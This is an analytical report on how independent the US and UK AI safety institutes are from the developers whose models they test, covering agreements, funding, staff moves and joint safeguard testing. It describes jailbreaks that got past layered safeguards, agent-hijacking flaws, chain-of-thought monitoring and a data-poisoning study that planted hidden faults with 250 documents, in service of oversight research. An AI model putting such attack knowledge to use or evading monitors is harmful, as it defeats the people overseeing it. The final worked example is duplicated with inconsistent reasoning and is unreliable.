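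By May 2026 the institute, since renamed CAISI, had renegotiated its earlier agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new terms reflect directives from the Commerce Secretary and America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. It refers only to "previously announced partnerships", which MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, identifies as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Neither source specifies any term that changed, so it is impossible to tell whether the companies gained or lost. The renegotiation does show that an institute's political superiors can reopen its agreements when their priorities change.

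In the same notice, dated 5 May 2026, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They provide for testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies may take part. NIST reported that developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. This statement describes the companies' practice rather than the terms of the agreements, so a company that has supplied such a model might not do so again.

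NIST said the agreements were meant to share information, encourage voluntary product improvements, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. It did not list informing the public as a purpose. NIST also wrote that the agreements were drafted to leave room to respond to advances in AI. Flexible terms could let CAISI add a test for a new danger without renegotiating, but they could also make it harder for CAISI to insist on anything specific.

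On 11 May the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site. The text of the agreements was not available, so the deleted page had been the main official account of their terms.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* says that, under their agreement, the company and NIST will develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows for assessing advanced AI systems. CAISI would gain expertise that it might struggle to hire, but a company that helps write a test can also prepare a model for it. Microsoft didn't say whether CAISI would test Microsoft's models with the shared datasets or keep other tests private.

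### The UK agreements

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed UK AISI, signed the three public MoUs. The government published the first, with Anthropic, on 14 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about online public services, scientific research, supply chains and startups. In the only paragraph about the institute, DSIT and Anthropic agree to "continue their research collaboration" on the abilities and security risks of AI systems and to work together on reducing the risks. The paragraph does not promise the institute access to any model.

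DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is even more tentative. It covers AI use in government and business, then infrastructure, and addresses security only in its last section. OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks, but every specific step comes after the words "may include". The possible steps include joint safety research and a new program for sharing technical information with the institute.

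Only the Google DeepMind MoU of 11 December 2025 contains a promise of access to models. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models". The text doesn't specify what the institute has priority over or mention access before release. Because the promise appears in a sentence about joint research, the company could arguably keep it by supplying models for research projects without allowing a full evaluation. This MoU is also the only one of the three with a time limit, 36 months from the last signature.

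On the same day, the institute announced a separate MoU with Google DeepMind that covers only research. The institute's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds access to its proprietary models. Neither announcement explains what happens if the two sides disagree about a joint paper.

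UK AISI and Microsoft announced a partnership on 5 May 2026, the same day as Microsoft's agreement with CAISI. The partnership covers methods for evaluating dangerous abilities and safeguards, as well as research on how chatbots affect users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's announcement also mentions collaborative testing of its frontier models but gives no timetable for access.

All three public MoUs state that they do not affect any binding agreements between the parties. This wording is standard and doesn't prove that binding agreements exist. But the MoUs leave out practical matters that every test has to settle, such as the model version and the length of access, so something else must cover them. In March 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with the three companies. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the full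 details of the agreements were on the government's website. His answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), named no deliverables.

### The terms side by side

In the table, "no term" means that the agreement's text is public and does not cover the point. "Unknown" means that only announcements or press reports describe the agreement, and they do not settle the point.

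| Agreement | Text public | Legally binding | Access to models | Publication and developer's prior review | Secrets | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US with Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Apparently not | Reportedly not | Major new models, before and after release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The same agreements, renegotiated by May 2026 | Apparently not | Unknown | Before and after release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
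| US with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Apparently not | Unknown | Before and after release | Unknown | Classified testing possible; other rules unknown | Unknown |
| UK with Anthropic, February 2025 | Yes | No | No term | No term | No term | No term |
| UK with OpenAI, July 2025 | Yes | No | No term | No term | No term | No term |
| UK with Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Yes | No | "Priority technical access"; no timing | No term | Data-protection law applies; no term on trade secrets | Ends after 36 months; no term on leaving early |
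| UK AISI with Google DeepMind, research only, December 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Proprietary models and data, according to the company | Joint publications planned; prior review unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK AISI with Microsoft, May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Tests of frontier models; timing unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The lack of terms on publication is more serious than the lack of terms on withdrawal, since either side can withdraw from a non-binding agreement at any time. A clause could let an institute publish its findings after giving the developer, for example, 30 days to point out errors and dangerous details. Staff could cite that clause in a dispute, even if no court would enforce it. Without one, the institute has to negotiate each publication with a company whose next model it also wants to test.

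### Promoting, buying from and testing the same company

Each UK MoU covers both security testing and economic partnership. Under its MoU, Google DeepMind will explore a version of its Gemini models for government departments and try to develop another based on England's national curriculum. Under its own MoU, OpenAI might take part in AI Growth Zones, the government's program for new AI infrastructure.

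Some of these companies are already government suppliers. Anthropic announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and said the project builds on its MoU. DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* notes that an OpenAI model runs Consult, a tool that sorts public responses to government consultations. Redbox, a tool that summarizes and redrafts documents for officials, used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *UK government strikes deal with OpenAI*.

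DSIT therefore promoted the same companies as investors, bought or used their products, and housed the institute that tested their models. In July 2026 the government broke up the department, but these three roles largely stayed together. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

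This arrangement could affect the institute even if no developer complained about a report. Suppose its staff find that a model gives dangerous help after a simple attack, while another team in the department is about to launch a public service that runs on that model. Publishing the finding would embarrass the minister who announced the partnership and raise questions about the purchase. Staff who expect this may soften or delay the report.

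Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may be more inclined to favor it in policy decisions. That was speculation about OpenAI's motives, and no public evidence shows that a UK partnership changed an institute's findings. A government that buys a model also has good reason to want the model's faults found early, since it will suffer from them. A department that uses several suppliers has less to fear from a bad report, because it can replace one company's model with another's.

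The MoUs deal with only part of this conflict. Those with Anthropic and OpenAI include just a brief, awkwardly worded statement that they do not "prejudice against future procurement decisions". The Google DeepMind MoU states more clearly that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in competitions for contracts, and that neither side intends to create a conflict of interest in future purchases. Australia's agreement with Anthropic, which also joins safety work to economic aims, goes further by ruling out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions as well as procurement (Australian Government, 2026).

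These clauses protect rival suppliers from unfair competition but don't protect testers from their own department. An MoU that protected testers would need to state that the officials who promote or buy from a company have no say over which of its models the institute tests or what it publishes.

Parliament has had difficulty finding out what the partnerships involve. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported that the OpenAI MoU contained no measures of success, and that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wanted assurances about what public data the company could use. According to Parallel Parliament's *OpenAI* (2025), Narayan answered a similar question in September 2025 by saying that the MoU did not give OpenAI access to public data or commit the government to any spending. Asked about deliverables in March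 2026, he cited the GOV.UK assistant, OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice and the institute's discovery of vulnerabilities as examples of the same cooperation.

The United States divides the roles differently. The Pentagon has its own deals with large technology firms, while CAISI sits in the Commerce Department. But CAISI is industry's main contact for testing and also has a mandate to help companies. The US and UK governments have linked their institutes to trade as well. The White House's memorandum of understanding (MoU) with the UK lists cooperation between CAISI and UK AISI alongside the promotion of AI exports, and Google DeepMind's MoU commits the company to supporting that US-UK technology deal.

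### The case for voluntary and confidential terms

Ministers and institutes defend voluntary terms mainly by saying that they work. When a member of Parliament raised the government's dependence on US companies, a minister replied that developers respect the AI Security Institute and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI is meant to inform governments about risks and help the companies strengthen their systems. When it announced its partnership with Microsoft, the institute called sustained two-way collaboration essential.

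One practical argument for agreements over legislation is that a law can require a company to hand over a model, but much less easily make its engineers explain the model candidly, share their best techniques or help when a test breaks. Agreeing an MoU is also faster than passing a law. The UK institute had access to unreleased models while the government's promised AI bill was still to come.

The record suggests that voluntary terms can produce a lot of testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. UK AISI had tested over 30 models by April, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, and Narayan credited OpenAI and Anthropic with fixing dozens of vulnerabilities before release. But these totals don't show how long each test lasted, which version the testers saw or which models they never received. They also don't show that a legal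 duty would have produced less testing. A law could set a minimum, such as two weeks with a helpful-only version, and leave companies free to offer more.

The case for confidentiality is strongest for test results. A report that describes how to defeat a safeguard could help attackers, and news of an unreleased model's abilities could help competitors or thieves. The government applies the same reasoning to whether a model has been tested at all. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, and said the institute aimed to publish results where possible, according to Parallel Parliament.

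That reasoning is weaker once a model is on sale. Naming the models that an institute tested before launch would reveal little to an attacker, and it would help readers interpret the institute's silence about a model. The reasoning is weaker still for the agreements, because a clause on who reads a draft first or how long the developer has to comment contains no dangerous knowledge. The UK has already published three MoUs, and governments could also publish testing terms and keep trade secrets in a private annex.

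### What the texts permit and what the parties do

Agreements can show what each side is allowed to do and which questions the drafters left open, but an institute may be more or less independent in practice than the text suggests. It may show a developer every draft out of courtesy, and a developer with a contractual right to review reports may never ask for a change.

Recent events also show how little the public agreements cover. Anthropic reportedly declined to give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model (ITPro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). If so, it broke no published promise, because its MoU offers research collaboration but not models. The MoUs also don't cover interference by another government. The US government reportedly asked US developers not to give UK AISI new models before release, then reversed the request by October 2026 (The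 Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

The gaps are wider in the United States. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI's successor has stopped publishing its research. Without seeing the agreements, outsiders can't check whether the companies had ever accepted publication. *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), from the campaign group Protect Democracy, uses freedom-of-information law to request a separate federal framework for reviewing models before release, which the White House also kept private. Even a complete set of contracts would leave out the informal parts of the relationship, such as a phone call about a draft or a tester's hope of a job at the company.

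## Where institutes get their staff, money and computing power

Governments fund both the British and the American institute, so neither relies on developers for its core budget. Both rely on developers much more for staff. Former OpenAI or Google DeepMind employees have held senior technical posts at each institute, and several people who helped set up or run the institutes have since taken posts at Anthropic or OpenAI.

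### Budgets and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, although most of the companies it works with are American. The $10 million figure comes from an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, which called the American body "tiny".

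Developers can pay far more than government institutes can. Fortune (2026) wrote that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly use cash packages in the high six and seven figures to attract and keep top researchers. Paying 100 people $1 million each would cost $100 million, which is more than UK AISI's annual budget and ten times the American institute's. Institutes would most like to hire the people who earn that much, though most of a developer's employees probably earn less.

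UK AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary of its technical staff and pays 28.97% of base salary into their pensions, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. The institute also advertises direct influence on government and research "without product pressure", and access to unreleased models. A developer that stopped supplying models would therefore make it harder for the institute to recruit as well as to test, an effect that the earlier calculation about when to publish left out.

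Public funding makes institutes depend on politicians, whom developers can lobby. By August 2026 OpenAI had asked US policymakers to give the testing body more money and support. Staff who owed a larger budget partly to OpenAI's lobbying would have a reason not to annoy the company, even if it only wanted a competent tester. Some reformers propose a levy on all developers, which might avoid this problem.

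### Computing power and grants

Money also affects what an institute can find, because AI agents can often do more with more computing power. UK AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed agents' measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, according to a summary on its blog. An institute that can't afford long tests may underestimate a model.

Suppose each attempt at a task costs $100, a figure invented for illustration. Running 200 tasks ten times each would then cost $200,000. CAISI, the American institute, had completed roughly 40 evaluations by May 2026. Forty evaluations of that size would cost $8 million, which is most of its budget for a year.

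A developer could remove much of this cost by letting testers use its model for free. UK AISI has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which it can use to run open-weight models and its own experiments. But a closed model normally runs on computers that its developer controls, so the developer can limit how much the institute uses it, whoever pays. Developers also buy computing power on a larger scale. In August 2026, Anthropic signed a $45 billion deal with a single British supplier, Nscale, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

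Outside money helps fund research that UK AISI sponsors. The institute's Alignment Project funds work on making AI systems behave as intended. In February 2026 it announced its first 60 projects, and money from new partners brought its total funding to £27 million, equal to about two fifths of the institute's annual budget.

A developer that contributed to such a fund would have no direct say over tests of its own models. But it could influence which problems researchers study if it helped choose the grants, and grantees might hesitate to criticize a company they hoped would fund them again. Both risks are lower if independent reviewers choose the projects and contributors can't attach conditions.

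### Staff who came from developers

Geoffrey Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before joining the British institute. He became a research director there and then chief scientist. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team.

Leung also became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says the job is to help the country "unlock the benefits" of AI and prepare for its effects. Leung therefore helps lead the testing of AI models while advising the government on how to benefit from them, which adds to the mixing of roles already present in the UK's agreements with developers.

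In April 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

UK AISI's directors have had more conventional government careers. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, moved up to a senior AI post in the institute's parent department, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His replacement, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and was returning there by August 2026, when Henry de Zoete, a longtime government adviser and startup founder, took over. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) mentions no earlier job for de Zoete at a frontier developer.

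A few prominent examples can't show how common such moves are. UK AISI says that its technical staff come from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", but it doesn't say how many came from each.

### The April 2026 dismissal

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct CAISI and dropped him within days. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic and had also been a researcher at OpenAI. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still being brought on board when the department selected Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. The Associated Press described Burns as having been hired and then fired. A department official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

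According to NDTV, other reports suggested that officials forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department's explanation is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it.

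If the account is right, CAISI lost a director over a tie to a developer, but not because anyone was worried about capture. A general objection to developer ties would also have counted against Christiano, who stayed on as an adviser. Staff would learn that links with a company the administration dislikes are risky. That might make them stricter with Anthropic's models without making them any stricter with its competitors'.

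Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration did not explain why. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. CAISI still had no permanent director in November. An acting director who also runs all of NIST has less time than a dedicated one to defend a small division's unwelcome findings.

### Moves to developers

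Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, oversaw its agreements to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in February 2025, shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. She is now head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. The change of administration is an obvious reason for her to have left, and her later job is not evidence that she favored the company. But the terms of the agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether they were unusually generous.

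Matt Clifford, who joined UK AISI's advisory board in November 2023 and became the institute's vice-chair, took a job at Anthropic in September 2026. He now manages the company's relations with governments outside North America. He had planned to continue as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that has a commercial license with Anthropic. A government department had approved this on the condition that he stay out of any ARIA business that raised a conflict of interest.

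Clifford joined Anthropic to represent it to governments while he chaired ARIA, one of the company's public customers. Chi Onwurah called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The Next Web noted that nobody had accused Clifford of doing anything improper. The dispute was about whether stepping back from particular decisions is enough when someone holds both roles. Clifford announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic.

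Rishi Sunak, who launched the UK institute as prime minister, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's advice letter on the appointment found no suggestion that he had made any decision in office in expectation of the job.

Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, in September 2026. He also joined its safety and security committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government work in the past tense, but the foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI. If the foundation was right, he was advising a body that tests OpenAI's models while helping to oversee OpenAI's safety practices.

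### Rules on shares, conflicts and later jobs

Officials can manage such conflicts by making people sell shares, keeping them out of certain decisions (recusal) or making them wait before taking a related job. The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* and *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* list the conditions for two senior figures. Clifford's conditions come from his separate appointment as the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025, not from his role at the institute. The OpenAI Foundation gave Christiano's conditions in a footnote to its announcement.

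| Person and post | Shares | Recusal | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth, chair of UK AISI | Sold stakes in Anthropic and two other AI companies; gives up any gain from a fourth | Government purchases from companies he has a stake in; his venture firm's investment decisions on companies within the institute's scope | No waiting period listed |
| Matt Clifford, prime minister's AI adviser | No new AI investments; no change to existing holdings without permission | Public purchasing decisions; investment decisions about AI companies | For 10 weeks, no investment decisions at his venture firm and no advice to it or its AI companies |
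| Paul Christiano, senior adviser at CAISI | Not stated | All OpenAI matters and all model evaluations | Not stated |

The government fixed the sale price of Hogarth's shares at their value in June 2023, when he took the post. He would therefore not have profited from a later rise in Anthropic's value, even if a good report from the institute had contributed to it.

The rules on later jobs are weaker. Clifford's 10-week limit applies to investing, and his published conditions set no waiting period before he can work for a developer. They only require him to talk to the department's top official about any confidential information he still holds. Hogarth must not share what he learns as chair with outside interests, but this is hard to enforce because a former official can use knowledge of the government's plans without repeating a secret.

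Recusing Christiano from every model evaluation protects the tests from his tie to OpenAI, but it also keeps one of CAISI's most experienced specialists out of its main work. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government AI unit, calls recusal standard practice for its own managing partner. Recusal works better for someone with a stake in one startup than for someone with ties to a frontier developer, because an institute deals with only a few developers and compares their models with one another.

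These conditions apply to three prominent people. An institute's ordinary testers matter just as much, because they choose the attacks and score the answers. Some may still own shares in a former employer.

### Shared outlook and inside knowledge

Former developer staff may bring the industry's assumptions with them, much as Kwak's bank regulators came to see finance as bankers did. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving wrote that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he valued fitted better inside a developer. He now calls that "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks safety teams at companies work within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and groupthink. A tester with the same habits might check only for the dangers a company has already considered.

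Irving changed his mind while working for the government, which also suggests that the outlook can fade. He is leaving the institute to start a nonprofit research organization, not to return to a developer, and will continue to advise the institute.

The argument for hiring such people is that they know how developers build and protect their models. According to Irving, when a company has already built defenses against biological misuse, the institute's testers can concentrate on breaking them. But when the institute began studying how to keep control of a disobedient AI system, no developer had defenses in place, so its researchers had to simulate some and then attack them. Someone who has worked on frontier models is better placed to judge whether a simulated defense resembles one a company would use.

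People who never worked for a developer can also find what it missed. UK AISI recruits from universities and the security services as well as from developers, and an outsider may try an attack that insiders think is pointless. Inside knowledge also goes out of date quickly. What someone learned at OpenAI in 2021 reveals little about how the company trains its models in 2026, but old friendships and any shares they kept may still affect their independence.

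## Joint research and joint testing of safeguards

An institute can learn how a developer's safeguards work now by testing them while the developer's engineers build them, whereas a former employee knows how the developer protected its models in the past. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of such work with the UK and US institutes. The institutes added short statements that referred readers to the companies for details, so most of the public evidence about this work comes from the companies themselves.

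### How joint testing works

AI developers usually layer several safeguards. To prevent biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent, its product that browses websites and carries out tasks on a computer, OpenAI trained the underlying model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology for a second AI model, called a monitor, which read them and blocked dangerous answers. OpenAI could also ban suspicious accounts.

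Someone attacking the finished product must get past every layer at once and may not learn which one stopped them. To use invented numbers, if three layers each independently stopped 90% of attacks, about one attack in 1,000 would get past all three, compared with about one in ten against a single layer. Testers who can have layers switched off therefore find weak points much faster. They can then look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a system to answer a wide range of forbidden requests.

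According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), UK AISI tested its biological safeguards in this way from May 2025 until after the company had released ChatGPT Agent in July and its GPT-5 model in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special versions of the system to follow up particular results. It gave the testers:

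- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only models
- its internal policy on what counts as biological misuse
- the monitors' chain of thought
- versions with some protections switched off, including account bans

Anthropic worked with both institutes on its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes daily contact during critical phases. The company supplied early versions of the classifiers, models with protection ranging from none to full, design documents and records of known weaknesses. Testers could see the classifiers' scores, which helped them judge whether a failed attack had nearly worked. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the access included training data, but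 neither company's account mentions such access.

### What the institutes found

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent produced the most specific results. Its staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released product. They found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain circumstances, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them, but it didn't say how long the released product had contained them.

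OpenAI wrote that CAISI initially thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. CyberScoop attributed that mistake to OpenAI's engineers, which would mean that a government team had corrected the company's judgment. CyberScoop was summarizing OpenAI's post, so its version is probably wrong.

UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards. Some led to engineering changes, some to better enforcement of OpenAI's policies and some to further training of the classifiers. In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI reported seven universal attacks that the institute found over four rounds of testing and that also worked on early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven.

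UK AISI found several ways past GPT-5's own refusals. The monitor flagged the resulting answers, but one attack got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching that weakness when it published the system card. The company argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

Anthropic listed five kinds of findings but didn't give a total or separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's. The institutes found some weaknesses before release and others afterwards. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single fault, which suggests the underlying problem was serious.

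| | ChatGPT Agent's security | OpenAI's biological safeguards | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | CAISI | UK AISI | Both |
| Weaknesses found | Two | More than a dozen reports | No total given |
| Most serious published result | Attack that worked about half the time | Attack that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards | Universal jailbreak that led to a redesign |
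| Time to repair | Within one business day | Not given; one repair unfinished when the GPT-5 system card appeared | Not given |
| Severity ratings | None | None | None |

OpenAI kept its full safeguards report private partly because publishing it could help attackers. But severity ratings and repair times would help attackers little once the company had fixed the faults, and they would let outsiders check whether it fixed the worst ones first. The AI Security Institute did not publish these figures either. It confirmed in a statement that both companies had provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

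### What inside access adds

Other testers attacked the same OpenAI products with less inside help, so their results allow a rough comparison. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, spent 40 hours on ChatGPT Agent and found three ways to get past some layers of safeguards but not all. It then spent 80 hours on GPT-5 without finding an attack that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers. Red-teamers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts against GPT-5. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successful attempts and concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

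UK AISI found an attack on GPT-5 that these testers missed. This supports the case for joint testing, though better access may not fully explain the result, because the institute also had months of practice on OpenAI's safeguards. It is also hard to judge how much danger the repairs removed. OpenAI noted that real attackers would not have the monitors' chain of thought or an account that was safe from bans, so ordinary users would have struggled to find some of these faults. A hostile government that had stolen internal documents might have found them more easily.

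With inside access, the institutes lost some control over the tests. When CAISI and UK AISI tested ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, they used queries that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's policies defined what counted as misuse. This matters mainly when attacks fail, because a safeguard might block everything on the developer's list and still allow a danger the developer overlooked.

Joint testing also takes up the time of scarce specialists. UK AISI's red-teamers spent months on repeated testing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which left less time for other developers and for risks that no company had asked about. The companies received publicly funded expert help in improving their commercial products. Many people use those products, so the public benefited too, but a government might still prefer to spend some of that time on developers with weaker safeguards.

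### Co-authored papers

Institutes and developers also publish research together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argued that reading a model's chain of thought is a promising way to catch misbehavior, but that it could stop working if developers change how they train models. Tomek Korbak of UK AISI shared first authorship with Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. Of the 41 authors, six worked at UK AISI and 22 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

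The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment, so a company had little data to withhold. A company influences such a paper mostly through what its employees are willing to sign. With 22 authors from three leading developers, the paper was unlikely to criticize any of them sharply. But wide support may also have made the companies more likely to act on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cites the paper in a section on how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, and reports there that GPT-5.5 did worse than earlier models on two of the tests.

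An institute and several developers might favor the same method and be slow to notice that it is failing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that recent models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which already casts doubt on the future of monitoring that reasoning. Its experiments suggest that suitable training could preserve the method. UK AISI also published a report in May 2026 on how oversight of AI systems could become harder, according to its blog.

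The division of work is better documented for a study of data poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious documents into a model's training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch and found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden fault in any of them, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models harder to attack.

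The authors came mainly from UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI and data science. They divided the work as follows:

| Part of the study | Who led or carried it out |
|---|---|
| Experiments that led to the main hypothesis | Ed Chapman (Alan Turing Institute) and Xander Davies (UK AISI and Oxford) |
| Largest training experiments | Javier Rando (Anthropic and ETH Zurich), with advice from two Anthropic researchers |
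| Most of the smaller experiments | Alexandra Souly (UK AISI) |
| Project leadership | Xander Davies and Robert Kirk (both UK AISI) |
| Writing | Robert Kirk, with contributions from all authors |

The central idea and the leadership therefore came mostly from publicly funded institutes. Many of the smaller experiments used open models and publicly funded computers, so Anthropic could not have stopped them by withdrawing access. The largest experiments depended more on Anthropic's staff. Souly and colleagues described publication as their own decision. They weighed the risk of encouraging attackers against the benefit to defenders, and mentioned no company veto. They did not release their code or data, so other researchers would have to rebuild the experiments to check the result.

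The finding was unwelcome to any company that trains models on text from the public web, including Anthropic. Based on the research on drug company sponsorship, one would expect more flattering results. But this was a fairly easy test of independence, because the study used small models trained for it and didn't make any Anthropic product look worse than a competitor's. A joint paper on a hidden fault in Claude, Anthropic's main model, would be a harder test.

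UK AISI's research agreement with Google DeepMind raises the question of who sets the agenda more directly. Isaac and Larter list three topics:

- monitoring models' chain of thought
- models that harm people's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly
- the effects of AI on the economy, studied through simulated work tasks

The AI Security Institute names only the first and third as initial topics. According to Isaac and Larter, the first two build on Google DeepMind's own earlier research. A developer can shape an institute's agenda this way without applying pressure, by offering useful research and models. The topics are reasonable uses of public money, but none directly concerns hacking or biological weapons, which the institute has to cover in its other work. Google DeepMind probably has the most influence over studies that need its proprietary models, since it could stop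 those by withdrawing access. The public terms include no way to settle disputes over joint papers.

Partnerships do not dominate UK AISI's agenda. Its blog also lists research on chatbots that misinform voters, AI systems that hide their identity, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Developers have less commercial reason to want these studies. However, readers can't tell from a list of finished work which projects staff dropped or never proposed.

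### Helping to build a safeguard and judging it

Both governments openly describe the institutes' work as help for developers. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says the president directed CAISI to work with leading American developers to "actively protect the private sector" from security risks. UK AISI also aims to inform governments about risk, so it sometimes has to judge a safeguard that its own staff helped to improve. Those staff may be reluctant to conclude that months of their work achieved little.

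The conflict extends beyond individual repairs. Anthropic credited the institutes with advice on what evidence it should require, how it monitors released models and how quickly it can respond to problems. An institute that helped decide how much evidence is enough would find it awkward to later call that evidence inadequate. In October 2026 UK AISI announced that it would work with industry and others to develop technical best practice for frontier developers, which could create the same difficulty on a larger scale.

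Even completely honest testers may develop blind spots. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one team finds 8 faults. A second team, working separately, finds 6, of which 2 are already on the first team's list. The first team had therefore caught a third of the second team's faults, so its 8 faults are probably about a third of the total:

8 × 6 ÷ 2 = 24

Suppose one team finds 8 faults in a safeguard and a second team, working independently, finds 6, of which 2 are repeats. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults, so if it also found about a quarter of all the faults, there are about 24. The teams have found 12 different faults, which leaves about 12 undiscovered. If the second team had instead learned the first team's methods, and 4 of its 6 faults were repeats, the same calculation would give a total of 12. The teams would have found 10 of them, so only 2 would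 seem to remain. The safeguard would look much safer although nothing about it had changed. An institute that has spent months with a developer's engineers may resemble this second team, because it has learned which attacks they consider important.

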